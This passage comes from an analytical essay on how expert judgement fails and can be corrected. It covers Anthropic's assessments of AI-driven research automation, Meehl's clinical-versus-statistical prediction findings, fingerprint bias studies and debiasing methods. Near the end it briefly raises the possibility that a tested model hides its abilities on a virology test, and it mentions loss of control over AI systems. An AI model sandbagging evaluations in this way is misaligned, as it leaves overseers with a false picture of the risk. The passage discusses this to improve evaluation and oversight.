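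The two edits would resolve two of METR's nine objections and make the description of the survey more accurate. Anthropic would still need a new survey to find out whether participants who answered "below 50 per cent" thought the chance was below 1 per cent. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and either a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1 per cent or a space for any percentage. It also suggested tracking signs that could give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently new methods use computing power.

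### What Anthropic measured next

Anthropic could assess some later models by comparing them with a more capable one instead of repeating the full argument. The May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests for automated research, among other dangers, and concludes that the model didn't exceed the abilities of Anthropic's most capable model. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 make similar comparisons. This is a reasonable shortcut, but if Anthropic has underestimated the stronger model, its judgement of the weaker one will contain the same error. The comparison also can't settle the question for a model that surpasses its predecessors, as Claude Fable 5.1 does in coding and problem-solving, according to its September *System Card* (2026).

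The August risk report covered acceleration as well as full automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as a result of AI. Estimating this speedup comes closer to METR's concern than asking whether a model could replace a researcher. The estimate is also relevant to Anthropic's current threshold, which a model can cross if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace.

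Anthropic's rating seems to have risen as well. The August rating for automated research stayed at "low", according to rud.is, but the overall rating in February was "very low". The confusion may have arisen because the February report used both phrases for the same risk.

The claim that research wasn't yet twice as fast is hard to compare with staff's own estimates. In March Anthropic had polled 130 research staff, many more than in February. According to gentic.news, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Both figures could be right. If AI made 60 per cent of a project four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. But staff may also have overestimated their gains, and a bigger sample wouldn't correct that.

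The amount of code merged offers another way to estimate the effect, though it also needs interpretation. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right about individual output, the company's research as a whole could still be progressing less than twice as fast as before.

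Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside developers. In September the company published a new measure based on such evidence, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic went through Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

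Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude at least did large parts of it under close direction, but none was at level 5.

The index avoids several of the survey's faults. It uses records of work instead of people's predictions of what a model could do, and a rise from 1 to 26 per cent is visible long before full automation. Level 4 also resembles the situation METR had described, in which AI carries out research that people direct. The February figure gives some support to Anthropic's original conclusion, since Claude was leading hardly any research when staff answered the survey, but it is not conclusive because a company may take months to make full use of a new model.

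However, Anthropic still made the judgement itself. It said in its September post that its own models made the ratings. A model that misunderstands what counts as leading a task may repeat the mistake across thousands of records.

In February the raters placed less than 1 per cent of the work at level 4, so roughly 1 per cent at most can have been placed there by mistake. If they were equally strict in August, such errors explain little of the increase. But that is a big assumption, because by August much more of the work was close to the boundary. It is even harder to put a limit on the cases they missed. If the raters overlooked a fifth of the work that Claude led and made no other mistakes, the true share in August would have been 32.5 per cent.

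Outsiders may soon be able to check the models' ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They could rate a random sample of the same records before seeing how the models rated them. If the sample included work at every level, comparing the two sets of ratings would reveal missed cases as well as false ones.

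## Why professions resisted findings about their own judgement

METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey concerned a single judgement, and no later event could show exactly how accurate it was. Psychologists, psychiatrists and fingerprint examiners make thousands of judgements, and researchers have compared many of these with later outcomes or with the same expert's earlier answer. The experts often did worse than they expected, and most carried on as before. When they objected to the research, they made some excuses but also identified real faults.

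### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about which of two methods better combines facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional thinks over the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, someone applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table of past results, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. The facts can include a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn.

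An early comparison came from Illinois in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied paroled prisoners. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime and age, and counted how many were favourable. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives the results as Meehl reported them. Predictions of success on parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time for two prison psychiatrists, and 76 per cent for Burgess's count. Predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time for the psychiatrists, and 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists had set aside some doubtful cases, whereas the count covered every prisoner.

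Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, depending on how strictly he chose them. The statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. Meehl thought it was too early for a strong general claim. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of reoffending, recovery from serious mental illness or success in training, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested an equation on the same people they had used to construct it, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is.

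Later evidence was much broader. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarised 136 studies of topics as different as medical diagnosis and business failure. The statistical method was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 64 studies, about as accurate in 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. A clear difference meant something like 60 per cent of predictions correct against 50 per cent.

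Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, the statistical method was about 10 per cent more accurate. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The 64 wins correspond to the top of that range.

Clinicians won only eight of the 72 studies that had a clear winner. If their judgement were as accurate as the formula, they should have won about half. They usually had more information than the formula used, and never less. Neither experience nor length of training made much difference. Grove and Lloyd later judged, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, that Meehl's conclusion had held up extremely well for half a century. Grove had been Meehl's co-author, but the figures support that assessment.

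Still, the formula had no clear advantage in about half of the studies. Grove and Meehl counted these ties in its favour because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl had estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the formula isn't always cheaper. A commercial service charged about $30 per case to interpret a personality test by computer, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually needed 10 to 40 minutes.

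Formulas are more accurate partly because they are consistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers to imitate how that person weighed the scores. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians didn't apply their own weights consistently. The equations removed this noise but could not remove bias in the weights. The gain in accuracy was small, but researchers found it again in 15 studies.

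### What clinicians objected to

Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections they often heard from practitioners. They thought most were confused or applied a double standard, and a short reply is enough for 14 of them.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| We use both methods | When they disagree about an applicant, someone has to choose |
| Formulas assume that tests are better evidence than interviews | A formula can include ratings from an interview |
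| We don't have a formula | Nobody can use what they don't have, but a clinic can often borrow or build one |
| The studies don't apply to me | A clinician needs a track record to show that |
| Formulas cost too much | They usually cost less than a meeting |
| We want to change behaviour, not predict it | Choosing a treatment means predicting its effect |
| Understanding a person doesn't require general laws | Even historians rely on general rules about how people act |
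| Our evidence isn't numerical | Staff can code anything they can write down |
| Statistics treat people as objects | A less accurate method serves the patient less well |
| We aim to understand, not predict | Patients and taxpayers are paying for good decisions |
| The probabilities are only estimates | So are the ones in a clinician's head |
| The studies cover too few subjects | They range from cancer recovery to football results |
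| Mathematics assumes a predictable world | Statistics deals with uncertain events |
| The world changes | Staff can recheck a formula, and change misleads clinicians too |

Another objection was that a formula developed in one clinic might not work in the next. It will probably lose some accuracy, but clinicians also bring habits they learned elsewhere. A clinic can find out how well the formula works by recording several hundred of its predictions and counting how many come true.

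Clinicians also argued that they would beat the formula if someone told them about their mistakes. Goldberg gave his judges the right answer immediately after each of 861 cases, and they still did much worse than a formula that gave equal weight to four variables. Feedback could help in other fields, but anyone who relies on this argument has to show that it does.

A more serious objection was that statistics describe groups, while a clinician has to decide about one person. Yet patients facing an operation want to know what share of earlier patients survived, because that is the best guide to their own chances. A formula can still miss a rare and decisive fact. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the equation.

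Clinicians took the broken leg as a licence to overrule formulas whenever a case seemed special. Whether this works depends on how often they are right when they disagree with the formula. If the prediction is a simple yes or no, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Suppose there are *D* disagreements and the clinician is right in a share *h* of them:

clinician's extra correct predictions = D(2h − 1)

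If a clinician and a formula disagree in 20 cases and the clinician is right in 12, the clinician gets four more cases right than the formula does. Since clinicians seldom beat formulas overall, they can seldom be right in much more than half of their disagreements. Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians who overrule a formula tend to be wrong. This is slightly too strong for the studies that ended in a tie, where clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

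The total could also hide some good decisions to overrule the formula. Suppose five of the 20 disagreements involve a real broken leg, and the clinician is right in four of them. The other 15 come from inconsistent weighing, and the clinician is right in five. The formula then wins by 11 to nine, but a clinician who overruled it only for the broken legs would have beaten it by three cases. Grove and Meehl accepted that this was possible and knew of no study that had tested it. They advised overruling a formula only rarely and for very clear reasons.

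Some direct evidence supported this caution. Meehl reviewed a study of 543 new students in which counsellors who knew the formula's prediction of a student's grades tended to predict them less accurately than the formula did, although the difference was borderline significant.

The statistical side also made mistakes. In another study of student grades, a two-variable equation and a group of counsellors predicted women's grades about equally well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.69 between predicted and actual grades. For men, the correlations were 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the methods didn't differ significantly, but in 1996 he and Grove called the difference for men significant. This hardly affects a conclusion that rests on 136 studies, but it is a reason to check the original numbers.

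### A fingerprint that matched the wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI decided that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had converted to Islam. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. The Spanish police disagreed, but the FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish matched the print to an Algerian man.

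*Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (Lack, 2006) lists the four steps examiners usually followed: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. An examiner studies the fingerprint from the crime scene, compares it with a suspect's, and decides whether they match. A second examiner checks the decision. In the Mayfield case the check failed, partly because the later examiners knew what the first had concluded.

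The Justice Department's inspector general found that the two prints were unusually similar. Examiners had also seen details in Mayfield's clear print and then thought they could see them in the smudged one. They didn't know his religion when they declared the match, but it may have later contributed to the FBI's reluctance to reconsider.

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether information about a case could change what an examiner saw. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he discussed the idea in 2004 with David Charlton, who supervised a British police force's fingerprint laboratory and edited the Fingerprint Society's journal. Charlton was certain that examiners wouldn't change their decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time, but they ran the experiment anyway.

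*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. They had agreed to be tested at an unknown time within the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

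A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair during normal work and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again declared a match, three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Five examiners is a very small sample, but the result is hard to explain by chance. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) note that examiners sometimes reach a different conclusion when they see the same prints twice. If they did so 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least four out of five would change their minds would be about 1 in 2,200. Even if they did so 30 per cent of the time, the chance would be only 3 per cent.

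The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of examiners who change their decision runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The false story, that a notorious investigation had already found the prints not to match, was also extreme. In a follow-up with six examiners, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary details, such as a suspect's confession, and most decisions stayed the same.

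Critics could also have pointed out that the errors in the first experiment were the opposite of the FBI's: the FBI had matched an innocent man's print, while the three examiners who reversed themselves would have missed a real match. The experiment shows that context can push examiners away from a match. Presumably it can push them towards one too, but these five cases didn't test that.

### How officials and examiners replied

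In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. The committee wanted Congress to create an independent national institute for forensic science, but Congress never did.

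The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in 2016. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but warned that false matches were more common than jurors were likely to expect. The rate could be as high as one in 306 cases based on one study and one in 18 based on another, though these were upper limits rather than best estimates. PCAST did not consider bite marks a valid way to identify anyone.

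Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations about which evidence courts should admit. The FBI and the main association of American prosecutors also rejected much of the report. Some of their criticisms deserved an answer. PCAST had set its own standard for a good study and put little weight on research that fell short of it, and an error rate measured among volunteers in a test may not apply to a particular laboratory. These are reasons to run better studies, but they don't support the near-certainty that examiners had often claimed in court.

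Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, asked about 400 forensic examiners in 21 countries about cognitive bias. About seven in ten agreed that it was a concern in forensic science as a whole, about half in their own speciality, and about a quarter in their own judgements. Many believed they could overcome bias by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. The three figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a field can have a problem that most of its members don't share. But many of the examiners who thought themselves unaffected must have been relying on little more than their own impression.

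A dispute about forensic pathology involved both a fair criticism and an attempt to silence researchers. For *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (2021), Dror, Melinek and colleagues gave 133 pathologists the same medical facts about a child's death. Some were told that the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and the rest that the child was white and had been with a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide.

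Dozens of pathologists asked the journal to retract the paper, but it didn't. They pointed out, correctly, that the researchers had changed the child's race and the carer together, so the study can't support a firm conclusion about race. They also argued that the carer's identity was relevant evidence. That is debatable, because a pathologist who counts the boyfriend as evidence of homicide may be giving a court the same fact twice, once through the police and once through a medical finding that looks independent.

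The National Association of Medical Examiners also complained to Dror's university and wanted it to stop his research. A complaint like this doesn't show whether the result is right. A better reply would have been to repeat the experiment with four versions, so that each child appeared with each carer.

### What laboratories changed

Researchers proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner learns things. For a fingerprint it works roughly as follows:

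1. A case manager removes details that have no bearing on the print, such as a confession or a criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features and quality.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first set of notes, but only within set limits, and has to keep the original and explain each change.

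This addresses the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case. An examiner who notices a new detail after looking at the suspect's print can still add it, but a reviewer will know it was added later.

In blind verification, a second examiner receives the prints without learning what the first one decided. The laboratory also has to send some non-matches for checking. If it sends only matches, as many laboratories have done, the second examiner can infer from the request that the first one found a match.

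Hiding the first fingerprint examiner's decision from the second could make shared errors much rarer. If each examiner wrongly matches 1 in 300 pairs of prints, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 pair in 90,000. If the second examiner knows the first decision and accepts half of the wrong ones, both will be wrong about 1 pair in 600. The rate for real blind checks is probably in between, because a misleading print can fool both examiners even if they never confer.

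The FBI changed its fingerprint procedures after the Mayfield case. Its examiners now record their analysis before they compare prints, and they use blind verification in some cases. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator has published guidance on avoiding bias, and a public laboratory in Houston mixes invented cases into its staff's normal work. Adoption elsewhere has been uneven, and no federal law requires American laboratories to use these methods. The methods take extra staff time, which a small laboratory may not have.

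### Why the evidence didn't persuade people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) used the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Their participants thought they were less prone to a range of biases than the average American. This is partly because people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by introspection. An examiner who remembers trying to be fair finds no trace of bias and concludes that there wasn't any. Appealing to the examiner's honesty won't help, because the examiner may be sincere.

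Professionals also had a lot to lose. Grove and Meehl gave the example of 20 social workers who write reports for judges and learn that two of them, with a formula and a supervisor, could do the work of all 20. Even people whose jobs are safe may dislike the idea that a clerk could match their skill. Forensic examiners also face a legal risk, because a defence lawyer can quote any admission of bias to challenge old convictions. The US government paid Mayfield $2 million and apologised to him for a mistaken fingerprint match.

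Yet Grove and Meehl thought poor scientific education probably mattered more than fear or pride. Many clinicians didn't know that anyone had compared the two methods. Grove and Meehl's explanation is plausible, but they hadn't surveyed practitioners to find out which cause mattered most. Their manner can't have helped much either, since they accused colleagues of "professional narcissism" and called one objection immoral.

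This resistance can continue because professionals often don't find out when their judgements are wrong. A psychologist who advises against releasing a prisoner never learns how the prisoner would have behaved outside. A fingerprint examiner who makes a wrong match may see the suspect convicted and take the conviction as confirmation. NASA's managers drew similar reassurance from shuttle flights that happened to go well. The FBI learned of its error in the Mayfield case only because another country's police had examined the same print and refused to agree.

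Professionals often reply that experiments are unlike their real work. This objection is weak against the studies Meehl collected, many of which used real prisoners, patients and students. It is also weak against the setting of Dror's experiment, because the examiners thought they were doing an ordinary task. It is stronger against the story Dror's team told them about the prints, because few examiners will ever hear such a story in real casework.

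Kassin and colleagues point out that examiners often know the details of the crime and may face pressure from detectives. An experiment using only this kind of information would be a better guide to daily practice. Charlton had been as sure as anyone that examiners were immune to such influences, but he endorsed the opposite conclusion after helping to test his own profession.

### When experience can be trusted

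The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that researchers are too quick to call people biased. One of his objections is to how they choose questions. In the early 1990s he and his colleagues studied overconfidence with general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger. People looked overconfident when researchers had picked the questions, which tended to include many tricky ones. When the team drew cities at random, the overconfidence largely disappeared. People were also much better at estimating how many answers they had got right in total than at estimating the probability that each answer was right.

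This is a good reason to ask how an experimenter selected the cases, including in tests of AI experts. A survey made up only of surprising AI results would make any forecaster look bad. But case selection doesn't explain the clinicians' results, because they made predictions about ordinary cases and still seldom beat a formula. Gigerenzer and Meehl also disagree less than their tone suggests. Gigerenzer recommends simple rules that suit their environment, and neither he nor Meehl would advise a parole board to rely on a general feeling about a prisoner.

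Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when experts' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict outcomes, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

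The conditions fit both histories fairly well. Human behaviour over several years is only loosely predictable, and no institution can change that, so a clinician would have trouble learning to forecast it even with good records. This may be why 861 rounds of immediate feedback improved Goldberg's judges so little. Fingerprints are more regular, but examiners seldom learn whether their conclusions were right. A laboratory can provide that feedback by mixing prints from known sources into their casework, as Houston does.

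People who forecast an AI catastrophe have had little chance to learn which warning signs to trust. Developers replace their models every few months, so a warning sign in one model may mean something else in the next, and no catastrophe has yet happened to test their forecasts. Someone who has worked on AI risk for 20 years may know far more about it than a newcomer, but their seniority and confidence give little reason to trust their forecast beyond the arguments they offer for it.

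Forecasts of AI test scores offer a better chance to learn from mistakes, because the results often arrive within a year. So far, expert panels have continued to underestimate these scores even after the Forecasting Research Institute published earlier misses. But the panels were mostly made up of different people answering occasional surveys, which falls well short of the sustained practice Kahneman and Klein had in mind. A developer's testers could get much closer to that kind of practice by writing down a prediction before each test.

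An AI developer can't follow Meehl in replacing experts with a proven formula, because there are no past AI catastrophes to test one against. For clinics without a good formula, Grove and Meehl suggested pooling the staff's judgements and turning them into a fixed rule. A developer could do the same by agreeing which test results would raise a risk rating. Such a rule would reduce noise but keep any bias the assessors shared.

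## Methods for correcting judgement, and how well they work

An organisation can remove a bias its assessors share only by changing how they reach their answers or by correcting the answers afterwards. The methods that need the fewest resources rely entirely on the assessors' own effort, while others adjust an estimate without consulting the person who made it.

### Warnings and counterarguments

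The easiest method is to warn people about the bias. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. He described the bias to participants and asked them to avoid it, but this made almost no difference. One probable reason is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. A warning also doesn't tell people how far to adjust their answers.

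*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared an appeal to fairness with a more specific instruction. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students given neither instruction found the study they agreed with more convincing and became surer of their original view. Asking students to be as objective as a judge or juror changed little. Bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

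An AI tester can ask the same question about a reassuring result. In the first section's example, a team that repeated a test only when the result was alarming let a dangerous model pass 49 per cent of the time. If the team ran every test three times and went with the majority result, the model would pass about 10 per cent of the time.

Counterarguments also help experts who have started from someone else's number, known as an anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave car experts a suggested price for a used car and asked for their own valuation. Listing arguments against the suggested price reduced its influence on their valuations. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments added together, so a few counterarguments may not cancel a strong anchor.

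Asking people for more counterarguments can increase their bias. In *When debiasing backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two. They presumably struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable. Unlike the blind procedures of forensic laboratories, this method also depends on sincere effort, which a manager can't verify from a written list.

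### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein, who co-wrote work on expert intuition with Kahneman, popularised the premortem in 2007. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader tells everyone to imagine a future in which the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns sharing one reason at a time until they have read out every reason, and the team revises the plan.

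The exercise makes criticism easier for people who would normally keep quiet. For a risk report, the leader might tell the team to assume that a year has passed and the "very low" rating has proved wrong. A junior tester may not want to say that a colleague's safeguards are weak, but she would find it hard to refuse when her manager tells her to assume they failed and explain why.

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. He cited an experiment, *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), that measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. A longer list of reasons is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the risk has improved.

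Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the whole premortem procedure in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. A premortem could lead a safety team that already exaggerates a danger to exaggerate it more, unless the team also imagines that the model proved harmless and the delay was a mistake.

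### Training

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports that early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success, which led policymakers to rely on incentives and on presenting choices differently. Incentives can work well when people already know how to do better, for example when a payment encourages a healthier diet, but they are less useful when people don't know they are wrong. Becker and colleagues offered to pay experts for accuracy, but the experts still got the direction of AI's effect on programmers wrong.

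In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues tried training again, using instructional videos and computer games that gave players practice and personal feedback. The results were better than the earlier record would suggest. The games reduced each bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months later. The videos reduced each bias by at least 19 per cent both times. People also improved on types of problem the training hadn't covered.

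Even so, a 32 per cent reduction leaves about two-thirds of the bias in place. If training had this effect on the biased panel in the first section, the panel's average error would fall only from 10 percentage points to about 7.

People in a laboratory may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see. To avoid this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing training transfers to improve decision making in the field*, tested 290 graduate students who didn't know that anyone was measuring their bias. The students took a single training session during their course and also had to solve a business case. Because of the timetable, some solved the case before the training and some after it.

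The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals failed in cold weather. In it, a motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day although its engines have sometimes failed. The case emphasises the races in which engines failed, and among those races temperature seems to make little difference. A student who also looks at the successful races can see that cold is dangerous and that the team should withdraw.

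Trained students were less likely to choose to race. The size of the effect is unclear, because the publisher's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 per cent and other copies give 29 per cent. If 70 in 100 untrained students chose to race, about 57 in 100 trained students would do so with a 19 per cent reduction, and about 50 with a 29 per cent reduction. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11 days, according to *Debiasing Your Decisions*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments that merely supported racing.

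This is the best evidence that such training works outside a laboratory, but it has limits. The researchers relied on the timetable instead of assigning students at random. Because withdrawing was the right answer, training that merely made students more cautious would have produced much the same decisions. A second case, in which caution was the mistake, would help to show whether the training improved students' judgement or only made them more cautious. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) calls for replication of what is so far a single field experiment. The students also had no shares in the racing team, so the result is weak evidence about people with a financial reason to prefer one answer.

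### A matrix for competing explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a written procedure. Richards Heuer, a career CIA officer, designed it to stop intelligence analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

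The idea seems well suited to testing AI models. If a model scores badly on a virology test, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may be hiding what it can do. The low score fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. If better prompts raised the score a lot, lack of knowledge would become a less likely explanation.

Analysis of competing hypotheses has performed poorly when tested. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The test used one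 artificial problem, so the method might do better on others. However, intelligence agencies had taught it for years without good evidence that it worked.

In a related paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) obtained a much larger improvement from simple arithmetic. The probabilities that analysts gave to mutually exclusive explanations often didn't add up to 100 per cent. Estimates of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, for example, could be scaled down to about 42, 33 and 25. The researchers corrected the totals and then averaged the analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent without requiring the analysts to think differently. The correction works only if the list of explanations is complete.

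### Adding a correction by rule

Kahneman once worked with a group that was writing a school course on decision-making. The members, including an expert on school courses, estimated that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how long similar groups had taken. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The group finished its course after eight years.

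In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects similar finished projects, measures how far off their forecasts were, and adjusts the new forecast by that amount. Nobody has to explain why the new project would go wrong, or even believe that it will.

Under UK Treasury guidance, officials correct for optimism bias in public projects by adding a percentage to the estimated cost, depending on the type of project. The guidance draws on a 2002 review by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, which compared the planned and actual costs of 50 large projects.

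| Type of project | Upper uplift to capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

Suppose officials estimate that an unusual rail line will cost £100 million. They start by adding the upper uplift for non-standard civil engineering, 66 per cent, which raises the estimate to £166 million. They may reduce the uplift if they can show that they have dealt with some of the usual causes of overruns. If those causes account for 40 per cent of the bias, the uplift falls to 66 × 0.6 = 39.6 per cent and the estimate to £139.6 million.

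The reduction lets judgement back in, because a team that wants its project approved has a reason to overstate how well it has managed the causes. At the lower uplift, the estimate for the same railway would be only £106 million. Staff who expect the uplift may also lower their first estimate. Even an uplift that is correct on average doesn't make individual forecasts accurate. If three railways overran by 20, 60 and 118 per cent, an uplift of 66 per cent would remove the average bias but miss the individual overruns by 46, 6 and 52 percentage points.

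Forecasters have no comparable record for AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that loss of control over an AI system has no historical analogues. Forecasters can still use a broader class of past cases, but their estimate then depends mostly on which class they choose, and past cases can't show which is right. A common rule for events that have never happened, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance in the next case at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n cases. The rule gives 4.5 per cent if AI belongs with 20 technologies that transformed the whole economy, none of which caused a global catastrophe, and 0.01 per cent if it belongs with 10,000 inventions of every kind.

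Developers could still build reference classes for smaller questions, such as how often they later raised a published risk rating. Forecasters' errors about AI haven't all been in the same direction, so developers would need several classes, just as the Treasury has separate figures for buildings and equipment.

### Structuring a panel of experts

When past records can't be used to correct people's estimates, an organisation can still control how it collects them. In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker may influence everyone else's estimates. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous estimates. Experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates.

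A three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). An American assessment of five nuclear power plants used several hundred experts over several years.

IDEA is a modified Delphi method that includes a discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it as follows:

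1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and makes an estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the group compares the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, again alone.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates.

Experts give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Thinking about the extremes makes it harder to settle on a narrow range around the best guess. Organisers can then convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 30 to 60 with a best guess of 40, and is 50 per cent confident in that range. To approximate an 80 per cent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 50, which gives 24 to 72.

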